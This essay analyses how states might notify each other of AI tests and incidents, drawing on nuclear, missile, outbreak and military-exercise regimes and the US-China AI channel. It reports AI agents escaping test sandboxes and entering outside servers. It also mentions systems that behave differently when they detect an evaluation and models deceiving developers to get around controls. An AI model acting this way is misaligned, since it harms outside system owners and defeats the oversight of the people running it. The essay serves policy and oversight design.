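If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, the state must report even a single case, whatever the answers. The state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to send the notice, through an office that the WHO can reach at any time. It must then supply details such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

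The WHO cannot inspect a country without its permission, but it may use unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government to confirm them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply or acknowledge the request. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

COVID-19 tested these rules. On 30 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices soon leaked online. The next day the commission published a statement about 27 cases. According to the WHO's timeline, its China office found the statement on the commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January, and they supplied it on 3 January, when they knew of 44 cases.

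China maintains that it informed the WHO promptly and openly. Its critics say that a cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia already required a notice, and that the WHO should not have had to find it on a website. They also point out that Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public on 11 January. The dispute is hard to settle because the 24-hour deadline runs from the state's own assessment, and outsiders can't easily tell when officials completed it. A government can also delay its deadline by assessing an outbreak slowly. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the regulations hindered rapid action more than they helped it. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without the government's approval.

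Reporting quickly may hurt the state that does it. In November 2021 South Africa reported a new COVID-19 variant, which the WHO soon named Omicron, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. A government that reported an escaped AI agent might likewise fear that other states would block its companies' services.

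### Military exercises

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Under the 2011 version, a state must give all the others at least 42 days' notice of a military exercise that involves 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces. The notice covers the exercise's purpose, dates, area and forces. If the exercise involves 13,000 troops, the state must also invite observers. Other states can request inspections, and each state has to accept up to three a year.

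In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad and declared about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number at which the Vienna Document would have required them to invite observers. Western governments believed the true number was far higher, with some estimates reaching 100,000, and accused Russia of splitting one exercise into several. The document counts troops who take part in the same activity "under a single operational command", so Russia could treat drills under other commands as separate exercises, even if they took place at the same time. Satellite photographs of camps and vehicles can't show whether two drills belong to one plan.

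Another exception covers exercises that begin without advance notice to the troops themselves. The state has to announce these only when the troops start. In February 2014, Russia ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were moving to take control of Crimea.

Another part of the document lets a state ask for an explanation of unusual military activity, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its border. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had not replied, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

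A much narrower rule has survived these events. Since 1989 the United States and Russia have had to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead. Alberque and colleagues report that both sides evidently still value it.

### The four regimes compared

| | Nuclear accidents | Missile launches | Disease outbreaks | Military exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release that could affect safety in another state | 1988 agreement: any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Hague Code: ballistic missiles and space rockets, without a firm definition | Two yes answers to four questions, or one case of certain diseases | 9,000 troops, or set numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery |
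| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 1988 agreement: 24 hours before. Hague Code: none fixed | 24 hours after the state's assessment | 42 days before |
| Contents | Time, place and nature, then cause and likely spread | 1988 agreement: date, launch area, impact area. Hague Code: class, window, launch area, direction | Laboratory results, cases, deaths, measures taken | Purpose, dates, area, forces |
| Recipient | States at risk and the IAEA | 1988 agreement: the other side's risk reduction centre. Hague Code: all members | The WHO | All OSCE states |
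| Means of checking | Other countries' radiation monitors | Satellites and radar; under the Hague Code, also yearly totals and voluntary visits | Unofficial reports, which the WHO can ask the state to confirm | Observers, inspections and satellites |
| Test episode | Chernobyl, 1986 (before the Convention) | 1988 agreement: Russia's strike on Dnipro, 2024. Hague Code: Russia's suspension of notices, 2008 | Early COVID-19 reporting, 2019–20 | Zapad, 2017 |

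### What carries over to AI tests

In all four fields, other states can get some evidence that the state of origin doesn't control. Sweden measured the radiation from Chernobyl, and Pakistan's radar followed the BrahMos. The leaked notices from Wuhan reached foreign disease monitors within about a day. A government considering hiding such an event has to expect that others will find out, which is probably a large part of why the 1988 agreement has worked without inspections.

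Outsiders usually have no comparable way to detect an AI test. It can run on the same chips and in the same building as ordinary commercial computing, and satellite photos of the building won't show what the chips are doing. If an agent gets out, the victim may be unable to identify it, as at Hugging Face, or may never notice it, as at Services Australia. A state could therefore break a duty to inform others about AI with much less risk of discovery than the Soviet Union faced in 1986, so copying the text of the 1988 agreement would not reproduce its record.

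This difference weakens prior notification the most. A missile notice works because the recipient sees a launch and can match it to the notice. With an AI test, the recipient has nothing to match unless an agent escapes. An earlier notice could then be of some use. If State B found an intruder on the second day of the three-day test and knew that State A had announced a hacking test for that week, it would at least know whom to call. But a state could also announce a test as cover for an attack. Alberque and colleagues see a similar danger in the agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches in one window.

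Most of the rules for handling an incident carry over better to AI. The nuclear convention's contact points and its short first message, with details to follow, would suit an AI escape. The 1988 agreement allows vague locations, which would suit only an advance notice, because the victim of an intrusion needs exact details.

Some triggers leave more room for argument than others. Officers would seldom disagree about whether an intercontinental missile had been launched, but a state can stay under a numerical threshold by deciding what counts as one exercise, as happened with Zapad. A developer could likewise split a large AI test into smaller ones. For AI incidents, a short list of questions like the WHO's is a better model than a single number, because officials can answer the questions before they know the cause.

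Requiring 42 days' notice would be far too long for a developer that decides on Monday to test a model on Thursday. The WHO's 24-hour deadline would be practical for incidents, but the 24 hours should not start only after a government finishes its assessment. It would be safer to count from an event that leaves a record, such as the developer's first internal report of the escape.

Governments will probably want to exempt military AI tests from any broad agreement, as they left nuclear weapons off the Convention's list. The 1971 agreement suggests that the United States and China could still promise to notify each other immediately of military AI accidents.

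An AI agreement should copy a less familiar part of the nuclear convention. A country without nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system there if it borders a state that has a nuclear programme but has not joined the Convention. The drafters evidently didn't want such a country to depend entirely on its neighbour's honesty. The equivalent for AI would be to help smaller states detect intruders on their own networks. A shared border wouldn't be required, because intruders can reach any state with an internet connection.

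## What governments have agreed and others have proposed for AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The agreements on reactor accidents and missile launches specify what triggers a notice and require governments to send one, but nothing the two countries have published about the AI channel does either. Several researchers have drafted plans under which states would disclose far more, usually to restrain AI development.

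### How the channel came about

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no joint measures. When Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing two years later, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced the agreement on 19 May 2026. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI and improving its governance but did not mention incidents.

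The idea of notices came from the United States, at least in public. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, was already calling the mechanism an initial outcome of the talks and a precedent that other countries might follow.

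Trump received Xi at the White House later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line. A few hours later, on the night of 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet that included the incident line. China's State Council published its own account the next day.

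### Two accounts of one agreement

The American wording below comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes it next to the State Council's English text.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
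| Are the talks set up? | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", but the State Council kept "AI". The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general. Researchers use it more narrowly, and in their sense no super intelligence incident has ever happened. Neither government seems to intend the narrower sense, but a state could use it as an excuse not to report an incident. Agreeing on one definition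 in both languages would be an easy way to remove the ambiguity.

Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism limited to incidents that could affect national security. Five days later, both governments announced a communication channel without that limit. The channel covers a wider range of "AI incidents", plausibly including minor breaches like the one at the Medicare portal. But it is a weaker commitment, because a notification mechanism at least implies that someone will report incidents, while a communication channel can exist without ever being used.

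Neither announcement looks like a binding agreement. Each government published its own summary in its own words, and they promised to establish a channel but did not promise to use it. A document need not be a formal treaty to be binding, however. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain had created legal obligations.

The two governments also disagree about whether AI should be governed globally. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Two days after the State Council's statement, a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental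 dialogue* (2026), he replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was still willing to talk to Washington. A third country that hopes to receive notices will probably find China easier to persuade in principle than the United States, though China has not offered to send any.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. EconoTimes paraphrased him as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models".

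If the final rules follow this wording, drafters will have to decide what makes a model a state's own. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a company in California can download one and test it there. If that test went wrong, the logs and the people able to stop it would be in the United States, even though the model came from China. The International Law Commission's emphasis on territory would put the duty on the state that can supply the facts. It would also cover an American model run in a Chinese data centre.

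Two disputes arose just before the leaders met again. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to Sina News (2026).

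Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In that account, he did not mention the incident channel. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

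The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists its subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts. The next day, Trump said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for "super intelligence". He also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). These remarks are compatible with a channel for communicating about accidents, but they give little reason to expect either side to announce its most important tests.

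The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the promised November session of the dialogue for 27 November. That report is the only source for the date, and by early December no one had publicly confirmed that the session took place. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a useful subject, provided that the duties also cover systems that are never released, since OpenAI never meant to release one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

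According to United Daily News, the two governments were preparing the session within their economic and trade consultations, and He and Bessent had led the September talks. One advantage is that both men have direct access to their presidents and meet often. But the arrangement ties the channel to negotiations over tariffs and chips, which regularly break down, and the officials who handle them are not the people who would read server logs overnight.

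The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Another result of the September visit suggests that the details may take time. After the visit, China announced that the two countries' armed forces were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. By November, progress had been slow because officials in the US administration disagreed, The Korea Times reports. The armed forces also have working groups that meet regularly, including one on crisis communications that met in Washington for two days in early November. It is unclear whether a warning about an accident caused by a military AI system would go through the armed forces or the new channel.

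### What the governments have left open

If State A in the three-day test were the United States and State B were China, the American government could use the channel on the third day to warn Beijing about the hospital supplier's server. The table shows what else the governments would have to settle before such a warning would be required.

| Question | What the governments have said publicly | What the three-day test would need |
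|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents" in September, "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech; no definition | A decision on whether copied files and a new account are serious enough |
| Contact points | Nothing about who would staff the channel | An office in each capital that answers at any hour |
| Deadline | "Prompt", in a paraphrase of Bessent | A number of hours, and the event that starts the clock |
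| Company reporting | Nothing in either announcement | A rule that makes the company tell its own government on the third day |
| Reply | Nothing about what follows an alert | An acknowledgement, and a way for China to send back what the supplier finds |
| Notice before a test | Nothing | A separate commitment, if the governments want one |

Within hours of the White House's announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would report. Nearly two months later, the governments had publicly specified only that the incidents would be "serious". They may have agreed on more in private. Secrecy would not hamper their own officials, but developers can't follow a rule they haven't seen.

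On the published wording, the channel does not cover a test unless it goes wrong, because a test that runs as planned is not an incident. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects might cover how each side builds a sandbox or monitors an agent, but not when it will run a test. A government could still use the channel to announce a test voluntarily, and might want to if it feared that the other side would mistake an agent's escape for an attack.

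Company reporting is probably the first of the missing rules to settle. The governments could improvise a telephone number, and even a trigger, during a crisis, but they would have no way to know about an event that a company had kept to itself, as OpenAI at first did with the Medicare breach.

### What specialists expect governments to report

The specialists who spoke to VOA in the autumn disagreed about how bad an incident would have to be. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

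The two triggers would lead to different warnings in the three-day test. Under Triolo's, the United States would warn China on the third day, because the agents entered a Chinese server without permission. Under Chan's, it would wait to see whether the hospital could still get its supplies, and by then the warning would be less useful. But Triolo's trigger would produce many more notices. A channel designed as a modern "red telephone" would quickly fill with routine messages if governments used it for every such breach. Read literally, Triolo's phrase "in either country" would even have required the United States to tell China that one American company's agents had broken into another's servers.

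Sisson was more concerned with how senior the recipients of a message should be. She thought that news of an incident affecting the command and control of nuclear weapons, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both countries' leaders. This suggests a way to reconcile Triolo's and Chan's views. Technical staff could handle unauthorised access of the kind Triolo describes, and refer a case to more senior officials when it began to resemble Chan's hospital example. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, whom each government could place in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

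Others expected less. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was for the two governments to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought both sides were reluctant to cooperate because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a good argument against expecting prior notification, but a weaker one against a narrow rule on incidents, because incident notices reveal less.

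Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. An American company would hesitate to describe a flaw in its sandbox if the description might reach a Chinese competitor. A Chinese company would have the same worry about a message to Washington.

### What the draft treaties would make states disclose

Most researchers who have drafted international rules for AI wanted to prevent catastrophe, and notices are a small part of their plans. The plans differ greatly in how much a government would have to reveal.

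A hotline would require the least disclosure, because a government would share only what it chose to say in an emergency. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, includes an article on one. The proposed treaty's main rule is a ban on developing systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The hotline is one of its supporting measures, along with emergency response plans and protection for whistleblowers. The whistleblower rule might matter more for notices, because an employee who knew that a company was hiding an escape could report it without losing her job, and her government could then tell other states.

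The Venice statement of September 2024 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where leading Chinese and Western scientists agree on recommendations. Its signatories went further, calling for an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted at least "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". A tripwire is a danger sign, chosen in advance, that requires someone to act. The signatories also called for incident reporting and contingency plans, but didn't specify who would report to whom, or how fast.

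Registration would have helped only a little in the three-day test. State A would have known that the model existed, and State B might have known too, if the body shared its register. Neither would have learned that the company planned to start several hundred agents with hacking tools that week. But if State B later found an unfamiliar agent on a server, a register would give it a short list of governments to ask.

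In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals and suggested a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if the risks were unacceptable.

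This goes much further than notice. In the three-day test, a competent security audit might have found the wrong setting before the first day, which no message to State B could have done. In return, State A would have to let outsiders see how its leading company works and stop that work, both of which a duty to inform deliberately leaves out. A government that considers AI the key to its military position is unlikely to agree to either, and the American attitude to global governance in 2026 makes letting outsiders stop the work almost unthinkable for now.

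The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement (Scher et al., 2025) would require the most disclosure. Because its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence, governments would have to declare where their AI chips are and let others check their use. It would ban training runs above a certain size and require states to report runs in a range just below that limit to a new technical body before training began. This is the only true duty of prior notification in the four proposals, but it covers training, so states would not have to give notice before a company ran a hacking test on a finished model.

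A halt would also leave existing models in use, and some of those have already broken into other people's computers. Governments that signed such an agreement would therefore still need a rule for ordinary accidents, in which an agent escapes and nobody dies, but someone abroad has to change her passwords. The four proposals mainly address far worse events, and ordinary accidents had hardly occurred when the proposals were written. Anyone who starts from one of these texts today would have to add a rule for such accidents, which is the provision governments would need most often.

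### The UN, the G7 and other bodies

By the end of 2025, the United Nations, the G7, the network of AI security institutes and the Council of Europe had all adopted texts on AI. None of the main texts requires a state to warn another state promptly about an AI test or incident, though the Council of Europe comes closest to requiring this.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, but Article 25 applies even to that research. Under that article, the parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts". Agents that copied patients' records during a test would fit this description quite well. But the words "as appropriate" leave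 the decision to the state that holds the information, and the article sets no deadline. The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It binds only states that ratify it. The United States signed it in 2024, and China took no part in negotiating it.

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Both are limited to non-military matters, and neither receives notices. A less prominent UN project, a global directory of contacts for serious computer incidents, may be more useful. Since 2024, governments have been able to list a diplomatic and a technical contact in it. Listing is voluntary and creates no duty to call anyone, but one state might already have a number for another.

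Under the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, from October 2023, developers should work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. The code is written for companies and other organisations, so a government that kept quiet about an escaped agent would not breach it. The AI institutes are slightly closer to the problem because some of them run tests themselves. Ten governments and the EU declared in Seoul in May 2024 that they would cooperate on AI safety science, and the institutes' network began work that November. Its members, which do not include China, compare methods and test models together. Membership does not require an institute to tell the others when one of its tests goes wrong, although Britain's institute has had such an accident.

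The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, does bind states to pass on warnings. When a serious incident at an important company or public body affects more than one member state, the authorities that received the report must inform the other affected states without undue delay. The rule applies whether a criminal or an AI agent caused the incident. But the duty begins with the victim's report. If the hospital supplier in the three-day test were in France and the intrusion also affected Germany, France would have to warn Germany. If State A were outside the EU, the directive would not require it to warn either country.

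## Choosing which tests and incidents must be notified

None of these texts gives a drafter a usable trigger, the condition that makes a notice compulsory. National laws help little, because most of the incident-reporting provisions surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* name an office to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. A rule between states can't be that vague, because the government that owes the notice would then decide for itself whether and when to give it.

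States could require prior notification of a test based on the computing power used to build the model, the model's dangerous capabilities, the conditions of the test, or the developer's own finding of risk. Each trigger would cover different tests. A trigger for incidents is much easier to write because it can describe something that has already happened.

### Computing power used in training

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and lawmakers use the total as a rough guide to how capable the model will be. According to Scher and colleagues, one H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

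The table gives some current figures. The EU figures come from *Article 51* of its AI Act and from guidelines summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The California figure comes from SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models. The lowest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues.

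| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Effect above the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's draft: any training run | 10²² | An international body monitors the run |
| Institute's draft: further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Ban |
| Institute's draft: any training run | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | One sign that a model is "general-purpose" |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties |
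| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer must report critical safety incidents |

A compute trigger works best as an early signal. Developers reserve chips before training, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass the compute threshold. Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, therefore says that a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it.

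But the figure describes the model, so it is the same for every test of that model. A rule based on it alone would require states to give notice of every test of a large model, however harmless, and of no test of a small one. Counting the operations in the test itself wouldn't help. Suppose 500 agents in the three-day test each produce 50 fragments of text a second, and each fragment takes 200 billion operations. The test would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's figure.

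*The Closing Window* (2026) sets two conditions for a training threshold to work: dangerous models must need large, monitored groups of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. More efficient training undermines the second condition. If the operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year (a hypothetical rate), then in four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's.

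Heavy computation after training has a similar effect. A finished model can attempt a problem many times, or reason at length before it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. None of the thresholds Ansari surveys include this later computation, which is already large. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a figure of about four times as much computation in use as in training.

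A developer can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Other methods are to train a small model to imitate a large one, or to spread the training over many small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues try to block the last method by monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but only about 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit on further training of an existing model.

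Any fixed number also goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's figure, which reflects the technology of 2023, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can amend the figure without a new law, whereas changing a figure in a treaty would need a special procedure. Experts also disagree on the right number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one proposal that would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and another that would set the threshold at 10²⁴.

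Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening, and that seems the right role for them here. A compute threshold can be used to identify which developers must have a reporting system, with a different criterion for which of their activities need a notice.

### Measured dangerous capability

A capability trigger would require notice once a model scored above an agreed mark on, say, a set of hacking tasks. Unlike a compute trigger, it would catch a small, cheaply trained model that was good at breaking into computers. It would also cover harmless-looking work by a capable model, such as the research task that led an agent into the Medicare portal.

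Its main weakness is that somebody has to run a test to get the score. The company in the three-day test wanted to find out how well its model could hack, so before the first day it had no result that could have triggered a notice. A drafter could presume that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's previous one until a test shows otherwise. Even then, a score soon becomes outdated, because better tools or more attempts can make the same model much more capable.

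A developer could keep the score low by leaving the safeguards on, allowing few attempts or choosing unsuitable tasks. The score might also be low without the developer's involvement, since some systems change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Stix and colleagues consider knowledge of models' capabilities and tendencies to be similarly limited. They advise governments to focus for now on factors outside the model, namely where it runs, what it can reach and what it has permission to do.

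### Conditions of the test

A notification trigger based on a test's conditions would follow that advice. The four conditions that matter most are internet access, disabled safeguards, a large number of agents and a long duration. More agents make more attempts at any weak point, and one agent's discovery can help the rest. A longer test gives them more time to act before anyone reads the logs.

A tester can read all four from the test plan before starting, and an official can check them without understanding how the model works.

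This trigger misses mistakes in the plan. In the three-day test, the engineers would have answered "no" if asked about internet access, because they believed the network was sealed. OpenAI could have given the same answer about the sandboxes from which its agents reached Hugging Face, because those sandboxes had no direct connection. The rule should therefore cover any network with a route out, including a route that only a setting or an approved download service keeps closed. A network with no cable or radio link to the outside would be exempt, which would reward the safest design.

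Developers could evade the trigger by splitting tests, much as armies have split exercises to stay under troop thresholds. They could turn a test with 300 agents into six tests with 50 each, or pause a three-day run every evening. They could also leave one trivial filter on and claim their safeguards were active, or call the test "training". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU rule that makes financial firms add up computer incidents with the same root cause. An AI rule could likewise add up all tests of the same model within a month. It should also explicitly cover training runs and count safeguards as off if they are weaker than those planned for release.

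### The developer's own finding of risk

The last option is to require notice when the developer concludes that a test is dangerous. The developer knows its model best and may see a hazard that isn't on any list of conditions. But this trigger misses every danger that the developer overlooks. For example, OpenAI regarded the test that led to the Hugging Face breach as routine.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, where public agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than companies, which must show that they stay within the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year. The paper found that AI companies mostly govern themselves and watch for loosely defined conditions that may or may not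 lead to loosely defined action.

A developer can easily evade notification by not concluding that there is a danger. A written finding of danger would delay the test and might help a future plaintiff, so lawyers would advise staff to choose their words carefully. The EU already depends heavily on what developers declare. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those on computing power and evaluation results.

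### Why the duty should attach to approving a test

If an AI treaty required notice only of tests that a government had found dangerous, governments, like companies, would have an incentive not to look for danger. A government could skip a proper assessment, as Costa Rica did with its border road, and never owe a notice.

The approval of a test is a better starting point, because somebody has to assign the chips and staff, and that decision has a date and a person responsible for it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trigger for autonomous cyber weapons, proposing that a state inform a committee of its own legislature within 72 hours of authorising the use of one. Outsiders may never learn who gave the order, but the state always knows what it authorised. It would still have to classify the weapon, but mainly by how it works,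 such as whether it can start an operation without a person approving each attack. A state could likewise classify an AI test by the conditions under which it is run.

A government might respond by leaving approvals to companies, or by keeping them informal. The text can prevent this by making a company's internal approval trigger the duty to notify, or the start of the test if nobody has approved it. It should also keep notice separate from permission. An earlier version of the institute's draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires states to report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before they begin. But a run may start only once the international body approves it or 30 days pass without a response, and the body can extend that period without limit. Few governments would accept those terms for a test lasting three days.

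### What a broad and a narrow trigger would produce

Suppose that developers in one country run 500 tests of AI agents a year and that 10 of them spill over into outside systems. A broad trigger requires notice if a test has reduced safeguards or any possible route to the internet. A narrow trigger requires notice only if at least three of the four conditions hold. The last column shows a rule that requires notice only after agents have probably entered an outside computer. All the numbers are hypothetical because nobody has published a count of such tests.

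| | Broad prior trigger | Narrow prior trigger | Incident trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices sent in a year | 400 | 40 | 12 |
| Spillovers covered | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Spillovers missed | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Notices per real event | 400 ÷ 9 = 44 | 40 ÷ 4 = 10 | 12 ÷ 7 = 1.7 |

The broad trigger filters out few notices. If the country announced every test, other states would receive 50 notices per real event, and the broad trigger reduces that only to 44. Each recipient would still get more than one notice a day from this country alone. The broad trigger sends 360 more notices than the narrow one and covers five more spillovers, or 72 extra notices for each additional spillover.

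The narrow trigger produces a manageable number of notices, but other states could conclude little from not receiving one. Of the 460 tests it leaves out, six spill over, a rate of 1.3%, which is not far below the 2% average for all tests. The incident trigger does much better on both the number of notices and what states can conclude from their absence, and it misses only the three spillovers that developers never notice. Its five false alarms are a minor drawback, since checking a server takes little effort.

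A drafter could reduce the number of notices under the broad trigger by letting one notice cover a series of similar tests. If each covered ten tests, the broad trigger would also produce 40 notices a year and still miss only one spillover. But a recipient might learn only that a company was testing hacking agents for most of March, and could do very little with that. On these numbers, a narrow prior trigger is worth having only alongside an incident trigger.

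### Severity levels for incidents

Existing definitions of a reportable incident mostly require harm to have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The EU's "serious incident" requires a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. New York has adopted California's definition.

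The three-day test would probably not count as an incident under any of these laws, although the EU's clause on fundamental rights might apply if the copied files contained patients' data. Even with these laws, the European Commission has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk. Waiting for harm also fails because developers see the dangerous event but rarely see its consequences. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate a case at once, even without harm, if a developer loses control of a model, somebody steals its weights, or the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compare this to the few diseases for which states must report even a single case.

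Four levels, based on what the agents have done, would be enough for tests. A state should have to send a notice at any level, and the level should determine only how widely and how urgently it does so.

| Level | What has happened | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access | The AI system has entered an outside computer or account without the owner's consent | Notice to the state where the computer is |
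| 2. Spread | It has moved on to other machines, or left software that runs on them | Notice to every state where an affected machine may be |
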